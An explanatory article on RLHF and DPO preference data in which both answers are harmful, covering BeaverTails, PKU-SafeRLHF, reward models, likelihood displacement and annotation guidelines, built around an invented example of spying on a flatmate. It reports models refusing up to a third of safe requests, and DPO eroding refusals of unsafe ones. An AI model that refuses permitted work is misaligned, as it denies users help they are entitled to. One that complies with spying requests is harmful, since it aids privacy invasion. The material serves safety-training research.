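# Safety labels on each answer when both answers in a preference pair are harmful

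## Preference pairs and how both answers come to be harmful

To build a chat assistant, developers train a language model first to predict text, then to follow instructions using written demonstrations, and finally on people's judgements of its answers. In that last stage, an annotator usually sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one, or the less harmful one if the aim is to reduce harm. When both answers are harmful, this mark shows which is less harmful, but not whether either is fit to give to a user. Some datasets therefore add a safety label to each answer. The annotator labels the answer safe or unsafe in the context of its prompt, without reference to the other answer. The best-known datasets of this kind are *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), both published by teams at Peking University.

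In an invented running example, a user asks how to read a flatmate's private messages without her noticing. One answer suggests watching her type her passcode and looking through the phone while she is in the shower. Another recommends a hidden app that copies every message to the user's own phone. Both answers help the user invade her privacy, but the app is worse because it keeps copying messages for as long as it stays on her phone. The symbol $y_m$ stands for the milder answer in a pair (here, looking through the phone) and $y_h$ for the more harmful one (here, the hidden app). The assistant could also have declined and suggested that the user talk to the flatmate.

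### From a comparison to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such comparisons to train a language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three phases. The first phase trains the model on demonstrations, which produces a starting model called the reference policy, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

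In the second phase the developer samples two answers to each prompt, usually from the starting model, and collects a preference from an annotator. The developer then fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score $r(x,y)$, where a higher score is better. The link between scores and preferences is usually the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

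The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. If the preferences concern harm, the developer fits the reward model by adjusting the network to lower the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_m) - r(x,y_h))$ over the dataset. This pushes each preferred answer's score above its partner's.

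Papers use the symbol $y_w$ differently, which can mislead readers. Rafailov and colleagues use $y_w$ ("winner") for the answer that the annotator prefers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the training method of that name, uses $y_w$ in its harmlessness data for the *more harmful* answer. The symbols $y_m$ and $y_h$ avoid this conflict.

In the third phase the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. A penalty holds it near its starting point:

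$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers from the policy. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those the developer fitted it to. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

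This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also gives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. The probability it gives an answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer $y'$ that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to one. If one answer scores $\beta$ points higher than another, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Training reweights what the starting model could already write, so the starting probabilities still affect the final ones.

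Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate, since it runs over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can compute from the policy and the starting model alone:

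$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_m,y_h) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_m \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_m \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy being trained. Each fraction compares an answer's current probability with its starting probability. The loss falls when the preferred answer's fraction rises relative to the other's, and the updates are largest where the policy still ranks the two answers in the wrong order. As written, the loss uses preferences about harm. For preferences about helpfulness, the more helpful answer replaces $y_m$.

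These formulas remain the common starting point. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, set out the same objective and loss before proposing a change to them. They caution that optimising for preferences might not make a model safe, because users can prefer answers with harmful content.

### Why annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness apart

That caution points to an ambiguity in the word "better". For the question about the flatmate, the hidden-app answer is more complete and the borrowed-phone answer is less harmful. An annotator who can leave only one mark has to weigh completeness against harm, and another annotator may weigh them differently. A helpfulness preference records which answer serves the request better, regardless of harm, while a harmlessness preference records which answer is less harmful. In the flatmate pair, the two preferences favor different answers.

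Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately at Anthropic. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. Others tried to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful answer. Reward models trained mainly on one quality then did much worse than chance on the other. Unrelated orderings would have given chance accuracy, so the two orderings conflict on these data. A single reward model trained on a mixture of both datasets still worked reasonably well, and larger models did better. Meta nonetheless used two reward models for its chat models, described in *Llama 2* (2023), because it held that one model struggles to do well on both qualities. It added that annotators can follow more specific guidelines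 when each task covers one quality.

Dai and colleagues found that agreement between crowdworkers was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the gain is real but modest. The difference was larger in the researchers' own spot checks, where they approved at least 90% of the separate judgements and fewer than 80% of the combined ones.

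In the medical study *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between two answers and rated both on safety criteria. In 19.8% of the votes, the clinician rated the chosen answer no safer than the other on any available criterion. A person's overall preference is therefore a weak guide even to which answer that person considers safer.

### Three kinds of pair

Once each answer has a safety label, every pair falls into one of three kinds. The *Llama 2* report gives the share of each in Meta's safety data.

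| Kind of pair | Safety labels | Flatmate example | Share in *Llama 2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | safe, safe | a plain refusal; a refusal that suggests talking to her | 47% |
| Mixed pair | safe, unsafe | a refusal; the hidden app | 18% |
| Both-harmful pair | unsafe, unsafe | the borrowed phone; the hidden app | 35% |

About two thirds of the pairs with at least one unsafe answer were therefore both-harmful. The true proportion was probably a little lower, because Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, and those would have counted as mixed. Even so, both-harmful pairs were more common than pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

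### How both answers come to be harmful

Both answers in a pair can be harmful because developers collect the data with harmful requests, to learn how a model responds to them. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues reused the opening questions from red-teaming conversations, in which people had tried to draw out unsafe answers. For PKU-SafeRLHF, developers had language models write most of the prompts, with harm ranging from minor to severe.

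Anthropic's procedure tended to make conversations more harmful as they went on, because red-teamers picked the more harmful answer at each turn and the conversation continued from it. By the third or fourth turn, the assistant had often already gone along with the request, and both of the next answers started from that point. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly. They considered it a poor way to teach good behaviour, and advised others who train for harmlessness to let annotators steer towards the better answer instead.

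The answers then come from a model that often complies. Ji and colleagues sampled the BeaverTails answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. They set the sampling temperature to 1.5, a high value that makes the model choose less likely words more often, so that the answers would vary. Annotators labelled 57.32% of the answers in the first release unsafe. On a different set of prompts, Dai and colleagues found 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful. They chose the model partly because it gives both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt, which produces mixed pairs as well as pairs where both answers are harmful.

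Suppose a model answers a prompt harmfully with probability $q$, and the developer draws two answers independently. Both are harmful with probability $q^2$, and exactly one is harmful with probability $2q(1-q)$. At $q = 0.8$, 64% of pairs are both-harmful, 32% are mixed and 4% are both-safe. Squaring the overall BeaverTails rate of 57.32% gives 33%, but the real share should be higher because some prompts get harmful answers nearly every time. Sampling more answers per prompt also produces more pairs. Dai and colleagues drew three to six answers to each prompt and compared every pair. If four out of six answers are unsafe, the fifteen resulting pairs include six both-harmful pairs, eight mixed pairs and one both-safe pair.

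Finally, the annotator chooses between the two answers. Meta's annotators had to pick one and then grade how strongly they preferred it, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/ unsure". Anthropic's crowdworkers also graded their choices, but Bai and colleagues dropped those with the weakest grade, kept no ties and weighted the remaining comparisons equally. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the Anthropic data, notes that the red-teamers had no explicit guidelines on what counts as harm and only had to pick the most harmful answer. Such a dataset would record the flatmate pair as "borrowed phone preferred to hidden app", and would record a refusal paired with the hidden app in the same form.

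Developers can avoid both-harmful pairs by constructing pairs instead of sampling them. For harmful prompts, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the language model of that name, describes pairs in which the preferred answer is safe and the rejected answer is unsafe, often because it came from a deliberate attack on a model. Filters discard candidates that do not fit their side of the pair. A person or an automated system must still judge the safety of each answer separately before pairing, so the procedure moves the safety label to an earlier step and depends on its accuracy.

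### Which is less harmful, and is this one acceptable?

An annotator can judge which answer in the flatmate pair is less harmful and whether each answer is acceptable. The borrowed-phone answer is less harmful than the app answer, but neither is acceptable. The harmlessness preference records the first judgment, and the safety labels record the second.

Some users of the data read "chosen" as "safe". Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, describe the training data for DPO as pairs of a safe, chosen answer and an unsafe, rejected one. They then had GPT-4o-mini check the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, and it judged 82.2% of them unsafe. It applied the team's own policy, so the dataset's own labels could give a different figure. Kumar and colleagues call the safety labels "effectively inverted", which goes too far, because by their own account the chosen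 answer is the safer of the two and the pairs are therefore in the right order.

The safety labels and the preference record different information. In a mixed pair, the labels settle the order, since a safe answer is less harmful than an unsafe one. In a both-harmful pair, the labels are equal, and only the preference ranks the borrowed-phone answer against the app answer. The preference alone cannot show whether the annotator judged both answers safe, only one safe, or both harmful. The conference slides for *Safe RLHF* (2024) give this as the reason a standard Bradley-Terry model is not enough for harmlessness, since deciding whether an answer is safe requires a threshold. Safe RLHF sets that threshold at zero on the scale of its cost model, a network that scores harm.

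## What a model learns from a preference between two harmful answers

Preferences alone can't set a threshold between safe and unsafe, because they constrain only the difference between two answers' scores. Suppose a reward model gives the borrowed-phone answer +1 and the hidden-app answer −1. Scores of 101 and 99 would fit the annotators' preferences equally well, and so would −99 and −101.

### Shift invariance

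Let $c(x)$ be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the answer, and add it to every score for that prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_m) - r'(x,y_h) = r(x,y_m) + c(x) - r(x,y_h) - c(x) = r(x,y_m) - r(x,y_h)$$

Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the constant cancels and the loss is the same for $r'$ as for $r$. Collecting more preferences does not remove this property, called shift invariance. A score of +1 from a fitted reward model is therefore not evidence that the answer is acceptable.

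The shift also leaves the trained policy unchanged, provided it applies to every possible answer. In the formula for the optimal policy, it multiplies each numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. DPO depends on this cancellation.

Suppose annotators ranked the two harmful answers to the flatmate question but never compared either one with a refusal. Adding the same constant to the scores of both harmful answers, but not to the refusal's score, leaves the loss unchanged because the refusal appears in no term of it. The policy still changes, because both harmful answers now score differently relative to the refusal. In general, comparisons link a prompt's answers into groups, and adding a constant to every score in one group doesn't change the loss.

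Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the learned scores rank the answers by their average win rate. The paper calls this the Borda count, after the voting rule. The win rate is a relative measure, so a harmful answer has a high one if most of its rivals are worse.

The loss in that proof includes a small penalty on the square of each score. If a developer uses the same penalty when fitting scores to a single pair, the two answers in the pair get scores of equal size and opposite sign, and every other answer gets zero. The example below starts from scores of this form.

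### A worked example with three answers

Suppose the starting model can give only three answers to the flatmate question. It recommends the hidden app with probability 0.5, suggests the borrowed phone with probability 0.4 and refuses with probability 0.1. The rewards are −1 for the app, +1 for the phone and 0 for the refusal, and $\beta$ is 1. Each answer's weight is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$:

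$$0.5\,e^{-1} = 0.184, \qquad 0.4\,e^{1} = 1.087, \qquad 0.1\,e^{0} = 0.100, \qquad Z = 1.371$$

Dividing by $Z$ gives probabilities of 0.134 for the app, 0.793 for the phone and 0.073 for the refusal. The severe harm is much rarer, as the annotators wanted. But the combined probability of the two harmful answers rose from 90% to 92.7%, and the refusal lost more than a quarter of its probability, although no annotator marked it down. This happened because the borrowed phone gained more weight than the app lost, which raised the total weight while the refusal's weight stayed the same.

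Now suppose the dataset also contains mixed pairs, which raise the refusal's reward to 3. That is two points above the borrowed-phone answer and four above the app answer, so annotators would prefer the refusal to them 88% and 98% of the time, respectively. The refusal's weight becomes $0.1\,e^{3} = 2.009$ and its probability about 61%.

| Rewards (app, phone, refusal) | Hidden app | Borrowed phone | Refusal | Total harmful |
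|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| −1, +1, 0 | 13.4% | 79.3% | 7.3% | 92.7% |
| +1, +3, 0 | 14.3% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| −1, +1, +3 | 5.6% | 33.2% | 61.2% | 38.8% |

All three sets of rewards give the same loss, 0.127, on the both-harmful pair, but the policies they produce refuse 1%, 7% and 61% of the time.

In this example, the refusal becomes more likely once its reward passes 0.35, even if the borrowed phone still scores higher, because the app's low score lowers the average that the refusal must exceed. To become the usual answer, the refusal needs a reward above 2.54, since it starts at only 10%. Changing $\beta$ to 0.1 while keeping the same rewards would make the policy in the second row of the table almost always suggest the borrowed phone, and the policy in the last row almost always refuse.

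A preference between two harmful answers misleads when the starting model already gives the milder one fairly often and nothing in the data ranks safe answers above it. Mixed pairs on the same prompt, which compare a safe answer with a harmful one, provide that ranking. Mixed pairs on other prompts can help too, because a real reward model uses one network for all prompts rather than storing a separate score for each answer. If the data ranks refusals above harmful answers across thousands of requests, the network will probably score a refusal well on a request whose pairs include no refusal. How well this generalizes depends on how closely the new request resembles the old ones.

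Mixing two kinds of preference in one dataset can weaken the correction. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that when a single reward model is fitted to both halves of Anthropic's data, its input doesn't indicate whether a comparison was about helpfulness or harmlessness. In an extreme case, half the annotators rank the three flatmate answers by harmlessness and the other half rank them by helpfulness, in exactly the opposite order. Each answer then wins half its comparisons, so the refusal gets the same score as the other two.

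### What DPO does to a both-harmful pair

DPO has no separate reward model in which a developer could look up the refusal's score, and its loss on a both-harmful pair depends only on the probabilities of the two harmful answers. In the example, a gap of two points at $\beta = 1$ means that the policy must suggest the borrowed phone 5.9 times as often as the app. Three different policies do this and have the same loss on the pair: the one in the second row of the table, one that suggests the phone 30% of the time and the app 5% and refuses the remaining 65%, and one that suggests the phone 85% of the time and the app 14% and hardly ever refuses.

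The loss also keeps falling as the gap widens, and the gap can widen even when both answers lose probability, as long as the more harmful one loses more. The lost probability must go to other answers, and the pair does not determine which ones.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace this to the penalty meant to keep the policy near its starting point. They prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset and does not restrict any others. Under that objective, if some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, each compared answer ends with at most $1/e$ of its starting probability, about 37%. For the flatmate pair, this would mean at most 18% for the app and 15% for the phone, leaving at least 67% for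 other answers. This shift is welcome if the high-reward answer is the refusal, which would meet the condition with a reward of 3, but not if it is a third way of spying on the flatmate, since the model would then be replacing one harmful answer with another.

Pipano and colleagues propose a loss that counteracts the fall in the preferred answer's probability, and they tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. When both answers are harmful, this loss has a drawback, because it helps maintain the probability of a harmful answer.

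### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred answers while the training loss improves. They call the displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used a single prompt, which asked the model whether it would agree with a statement, and answers of one token (a word or piece of a word). The team trained three small models with DPO to prefer one answer to another. With "No" preferred to "Never", the probability of "No" in the model OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its steepest drop, averaged over runs. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, so a developer who stopped then would have had a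 model more likely to reply "Yes". The rise did not last in OLMo-1B, and by step 100 the largest gains had gone to other spellings of "no".

A language model has a vector for each token and gives higher probability to tokens whose vectors align with its internal state. Training it to prefer "No" over "Never" moves that state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels much of what the two words share, and the remainder can align with a word of the opposite meaning, which makes that word more likely.

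For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal states. Write $H(y)$ for the sum of the state vectors that the model produces while reading answer $y$. For a both-harmful pair the score is

$$\text{CHES}(y_m, y_h) = \langle H(y_m), H(y_h)\rangle - \lVert H(y_m) \rVert^2$$

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A higher value means a more similar pair and, according to their analysis, more displacement. They checked this on a general instruction-following dataset by training on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The preferred answers lost more probability the higher the group's score, while the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

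The experiment closest to safety training used DPO solely to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. The models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most of these requests. The team sampled two answers to each request, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out requests.

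These were mostly both-safe pairs, so the main results cover the opposite case from a both-harmful pair. But the team also trained each model only on pairs of two non-refusals, and refusal rates fell as they had on the full dataset. This is the closest the experiments come to a direct test of both-harmful pairs. It is inexact because the reward model used to break ties was not meant to judge which answer was less harmful, and breaking ties at random on the full dataset gave similar results. The test does show that DPO on pairs of compliant answers can make a model refuse less often, even though none of those pairs contains a refusal.

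Two remedies prevented the drop in refusals, and they suggest that where the lost probability goes matters more than the loss itself. First, the team built mixed pairs, each with one answer that people had labelled a refusal and one they had labelled a non-refusal. The preferred answers became more likely and refusal rates did not fall. Second, the team kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Refusal rates rose, although the preferred answers still lost probability. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when the team kept more. Mixed pairs tended to score lower on similarity than pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals, so the filter kept a larger share of the mixed pairs, which contain an acceptable answer.

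Later papers agree that there is a gap in DPO's guarantee, but its cause is less settled. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that probability can shift to other non-preferred answers, especially those that were already likely. If the model usually complies with harmful requests, those answers would often be harmful. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also finds that when both answers in a pair lose probability, the lost probability moves to answers outside the training data.

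*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single training step on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, as intended. It also made answers close in meaning to the preferred one more likely, and the paper suggests that this spillover between many pairs may explain displacement. If the same happens with a both-harmful pair, a preference for the borrowed phone would also promote other mild ways of spying. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats Razin and colleagues' results only as evidence that similar pairs might contribute more than others, and notes that the studies blaming similarity have measured it in different ways. Razin and colleagues expect displacement to be mostly benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well. Their models had at most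 eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's largest assistants is an open question.

### How often the preferred answer is unsafe

This would matter little if preferred answers were nearly always acceptable. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* checked whether they were in the harmlessness half of Anthropic's public data. The auditors first read 400 conversations to settle on categories. They then hand-labelled a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 conversations that crowdworkers had preferred, judging each without reference to the rejected alternative.

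They found 43.7% of the preferred conversations harmful, meaning that the assistant carried out the request or voiced harmful opinions about a minority group. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. In the remaining 11.8%, which were acceptable, the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. If the crowdworkers ranked the answers correctly, then wherever the preferred answer was harmful, the rejected one was too.

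One person labelled each conversation, and these judgements are not clear-cut. When the team labelled 400 conversations a second time, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Individual conversations changed category, but the number labelled harmful was similar, at 162 in one round and 170 in the other, so the overall share is more reliable than any single label. The share also depends on how people built the dataset. In a much smaller benchmark that tests for harmlessness, the same team judged only 12% of the conversations harmful and 62% acceptable.

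In the medical study *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians judged answers from 13 language models without knowing which model had written each one. They rated answers from −2 to +2, where −1 or below marks a clinically meaningful failure. In 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician voted on a pair of answers and rated both, so the researchers could compare each vote with that clinician's own safety scores.

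| Criterion | Preferred answer rated worse | Preferred answer rated no better |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Managing uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% |

The second column includes the first, so most of it is ties. Clinicians rarely chose the answer they had rated more harmful, but in 42% of the votes they had rated the two answers equally harmless, so something other than that rating decided the choice. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

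In this study, the model that clinicians preferred most had harmlessness failures in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up. The models did not all face the same cases, so these figures do not rank their safety, but the first shows that a high preference score can accompany frequent failures. Even preferences that almost always put answers in the right order can leave open how safe the preferred answer is. The study does not specifically test pairs in which both answers are harmful. Clinicians chose the better answer overall, not the less harmful one, and the study does not separate ties between two good answers from ties between two dangerous ones.

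### What the ranking is still worth

A preference between two harmful answers still has some value. If an assistant is going to give a harmful answer, suggesting the borrowed phone does less damage than recommending the hidden app.

The worked example supports this once the harms have weights. If the borrowed phone counts as one unit of harm and the app as three, the starting model causes 1.90 units per answer on average. Training on the preference alone lowers the average to 1.20, although the model gives a harmful answer slightly more often. The average falls as long as the app is weighted as at least 8% worse than the phone. Developers would record this training run as a small failure if they tracked only the share of unsafe answers, or as a large success if they tracked only the severe harms.

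The preference also remains useful after mixed pairs have corrected the refusal's score. With the refusal at 3, the average harm is 0.50 units. If the developer instead drops the both-harmful pair, as some methods do, both harmful answers score zero. The policy then refuses more often, 69% of the time instead of 61%, but the app is again more likely than the phone, and the average harm rises to 0.65 units.

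Models trained on this kind of data can also become more cautious overall. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* took three older models with little safety training, fine-tuned them on the preferred answers and then applied DPO. It trained one version of each model on only Anthropic's helpfulness data and the other on the full dataset, including the harmlessness half, where many of the preferred answers are harmful.

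| Model | Unsafe requests refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe requests refused, full data | Safe requests refused, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.08% | 61.24% | 33.74% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.40% | 44.24% | 16.00% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.98% | 62.54% | 25.95% |

Refusals of unsafe requests rose steeply, whereas Razin and colleagues saw them fall. Unlike the models in that study, these hardly refused at all beforehand, and the first training stage taught them to imitate the preferred answers in the harmlessness data, more than half of which were refusals or failures to answer. The gain is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and many of the new answers apologised for not understanding the question. The models also refused between 16% and 34% of safe requests. Since the full dataset mixes all kinds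 of pair, it is unclear from this result what the both-harmful pairs contributed. But the result does rule out the claim that a dataset full of such pairs must make a model more compliant.

Even with mixed pairs, the ranking does not measure how much more harmful one answer is than another. The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores reflects how consistently annotators prefer one answer. It is large when nearly all of them notice that one answer is slightly worse, and small when they split because few recognise that one answer does grave damage. The weights of one and three in the example came from outside the preferences, and any real estimate of how much worse the app is would also have to come from outside them.

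## How annotators label each answer and then compare the two

Preferences don't set a threshold between safe and unsafe, so annotators have to set it by judging each answer separately. At first, Ji and colleagues had BeaverTails crowdworkers decide whether the answers were safe and then rank them straight away. They could not use much of the ranking data from the first two weeks, because crowdworkers and researchers disagreed about what makes a reply to a harmful question harmless. Ji and colleagues think a ranking means little unless the safety labels are right.

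They then split the work into two stages, labeling the answers first and ranking them second, and replaced the broad question of whether an answer is safe with a list of specific harms. Agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%. Dai and colleagues used the same stages and list for Safe RLHF, and PKU-SafeRLHF kept the stages but lengthened the list.

### Labelling one answer at a time

In the first stage, an annotator reads the flatmate question with one of its answers, such as the hidden app, and checks the pair against 14 kinds of harm. The BeaverTails list consists of hate speech; discrimination; violence; financial and property crime; privacy violation; drugs and weapons; non-violent unethical behaviour; sexual content; controversial topics; misinformation about ethics, law and safety; terrorism and organised crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. The answer is safe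 only if it poses no risk in any category. The hidden app answer is unsafe because it clearly falls under privacy violation, which covers unauthorised access to personal data.

The answer about the borrowed phone fails on the same category, so both answers in the pair are harmful. The annotator might also tick non-violent unethical behaviour for either answer, since that category includes betraying someone's trust. Ji and colleagues observed that an answer with several categories is not necessarily more harmful than an answer with one, so counting categories can't replace ranking the answers.

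Some categories are broader than their names suggest, and others are narrower. Under "controversial topics", a strong opinion about a politician's supporters makes an answer unsafe. Misinformation counts as unsafe only when it relates to safety, law or morality. In one of the guideline's examples, annotators were to label an answer safe even though its account of what happened on January 6th was completely wrong. A safe label therefore doesn't indicate that an answer is correct or useful.

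In the first BeaverTails release, each of the 30,207 answers has a label from one crowdworker. The second release has 333,963 labels for 99,734 different answers because about three people labelled each one, so counting its rows counts most answers several times.

### Why a safe reply to a dangerous question counts as safe

The flatmate question is a request for help with spying. If annotators judged the question alone, they would have to label every answer unsafe, including a refusal, and the label could not distinguish refusing from helping. Under the BeaverTails guidelines, annotators judge the question and answer together, because a well-chosen answer can remove the risk that the question raises. Ji and colleagues call such a combination "risk-neutral". Both refusals in the flatmate example qualify.

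An answer that is harmless by itself can also be unsafe when read with its prompt. For example, annotators had to label "I agree!" unsafe as a reply to a bigoted claim about an ethnic group. Under the guidelines, a reply to a prejudiced question is unsafe unless it rebuts, opposes or discourages the prejudice.

The team also had a practical reason to label the question and answer together. A filter that scores each message separately tends to block the user's question before the assistant can respond, even when a good response would have redirected the user. A filter trained on joint labels can let the question through and check the reply. Annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF followed the same principle. They labeled an answer safe if it avoided giving help that could lead to harm, whatever the user asked, and unsafe if it could promote harm directly or indirectly.

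The word "indirectly" leaves room for dispute. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for checking answers against a written safety policy, compared PKU-SafeRLHF's labels with a stricter rubric. Most of the labels that changed were for borderline answers that neutrally presented facts relevant to a harm. A factual account of how monitoring apps work, given in reply to the flatmate question, would be an example.

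### Ranking the two answers

In the second stage, an annotator sees the flatmate question, both answers and the labels from the first stage, and ranks the answers twice.

Under the BeaverTails guidelines, annotators judge helpfulness only by whether the answer accomplishes the task, disregarding law and morality. By this standard, a more detailed plan for a crime is more helpful than a vague one, so the hidden-app answer ranks higher.

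The borrowed-phone answer is preferred for harmlessness. When two answers seemed about equally safe, annotators were to favour the one with more objective evidence, a more balanced view and less legal risk. A refusal that added advice or explained the law ranked above a bare refusal. Most of this guidance suits pairs of acceptable answers. It is less useful when both answers describe ways of spying on a flatmate, because the annotator mainly has to weigh one harm against another. Annotators who could not separate two answers were to use their best judgement, and could mark their confidence on a scale from 0 to 3.

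When ranking answers for harmlessness, annotators must always place an answer labeled safe above one labeled unsafe, and the guidelines call any other order a logical error. An annotator who thinks a label is wrong can flag it, and the research team then re-evaluates the comparisons that involve that answer.

This rule derives the harmlessness preference in a mixed pair from the labels, so the preference is not an independent check on them. If the first annotator had mistakenly labelled the hidden app safe and the borrowed phone unsafe, the rule would have put the app first unless someone flagged the mistake. In a both-harmful pair, the second annotator judges which answer is less harmful.

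### What PKU-SafeRLHF contains

PKU-SafeRLHF has 44.6k prompts, 265k labelled answers (about six per prompt) and 166.8k preference records. Annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately in some records and gave a single overall preference that weighed one against the other in the rest, so that researchers could compare the two ways of collecting data on the same answers.

Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts. Ji and colleagues selected 30 example prompts for each category of harm and drafted safety guidelines for a model to break. They had the model write prompts in groups of three, rising from minor to severe harm. Alpaca3-70B wrote most of them. It also lengthened prompts by adding a reason for the request. For example, the flatmate question might begin with a complaint about the flatmate's behaviour.

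The answers come from three much smaller models: Alpaca-7B, which had already supplied answers for BeaverTails, and the newer Alpaca2-7B and Alpaca3-8B. The team made the newer two by fine-tuning base versions of Meta's Llama models on the same 52,000 instruction examples. It avoided ready-made chat models partly so that others could inspect the training data, and kept the models small so that other researchers could afford to train them. A chat model already trained to refuse would also have given fewer harmful answers, which would have changed the mix of pairs.

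To form a pair, the team generated one answer and then ten candidates for its partner. Software compared their meanings and kept the three candidates least like the first answer. After a check for garbled text, the team picked one of the remaining candidates at random. BeaverTails had contained garbled answers because sampling at a high temperature sometimes produces nonsense, and Ji and colleagues report 32% less garbled or unclear text in the newer dataset. Choosing dissimilar answers also gives annotators something to compare, because two harmful answers are then more likely to propose different things, as in the flatmate pair, than to reword the same proposal.

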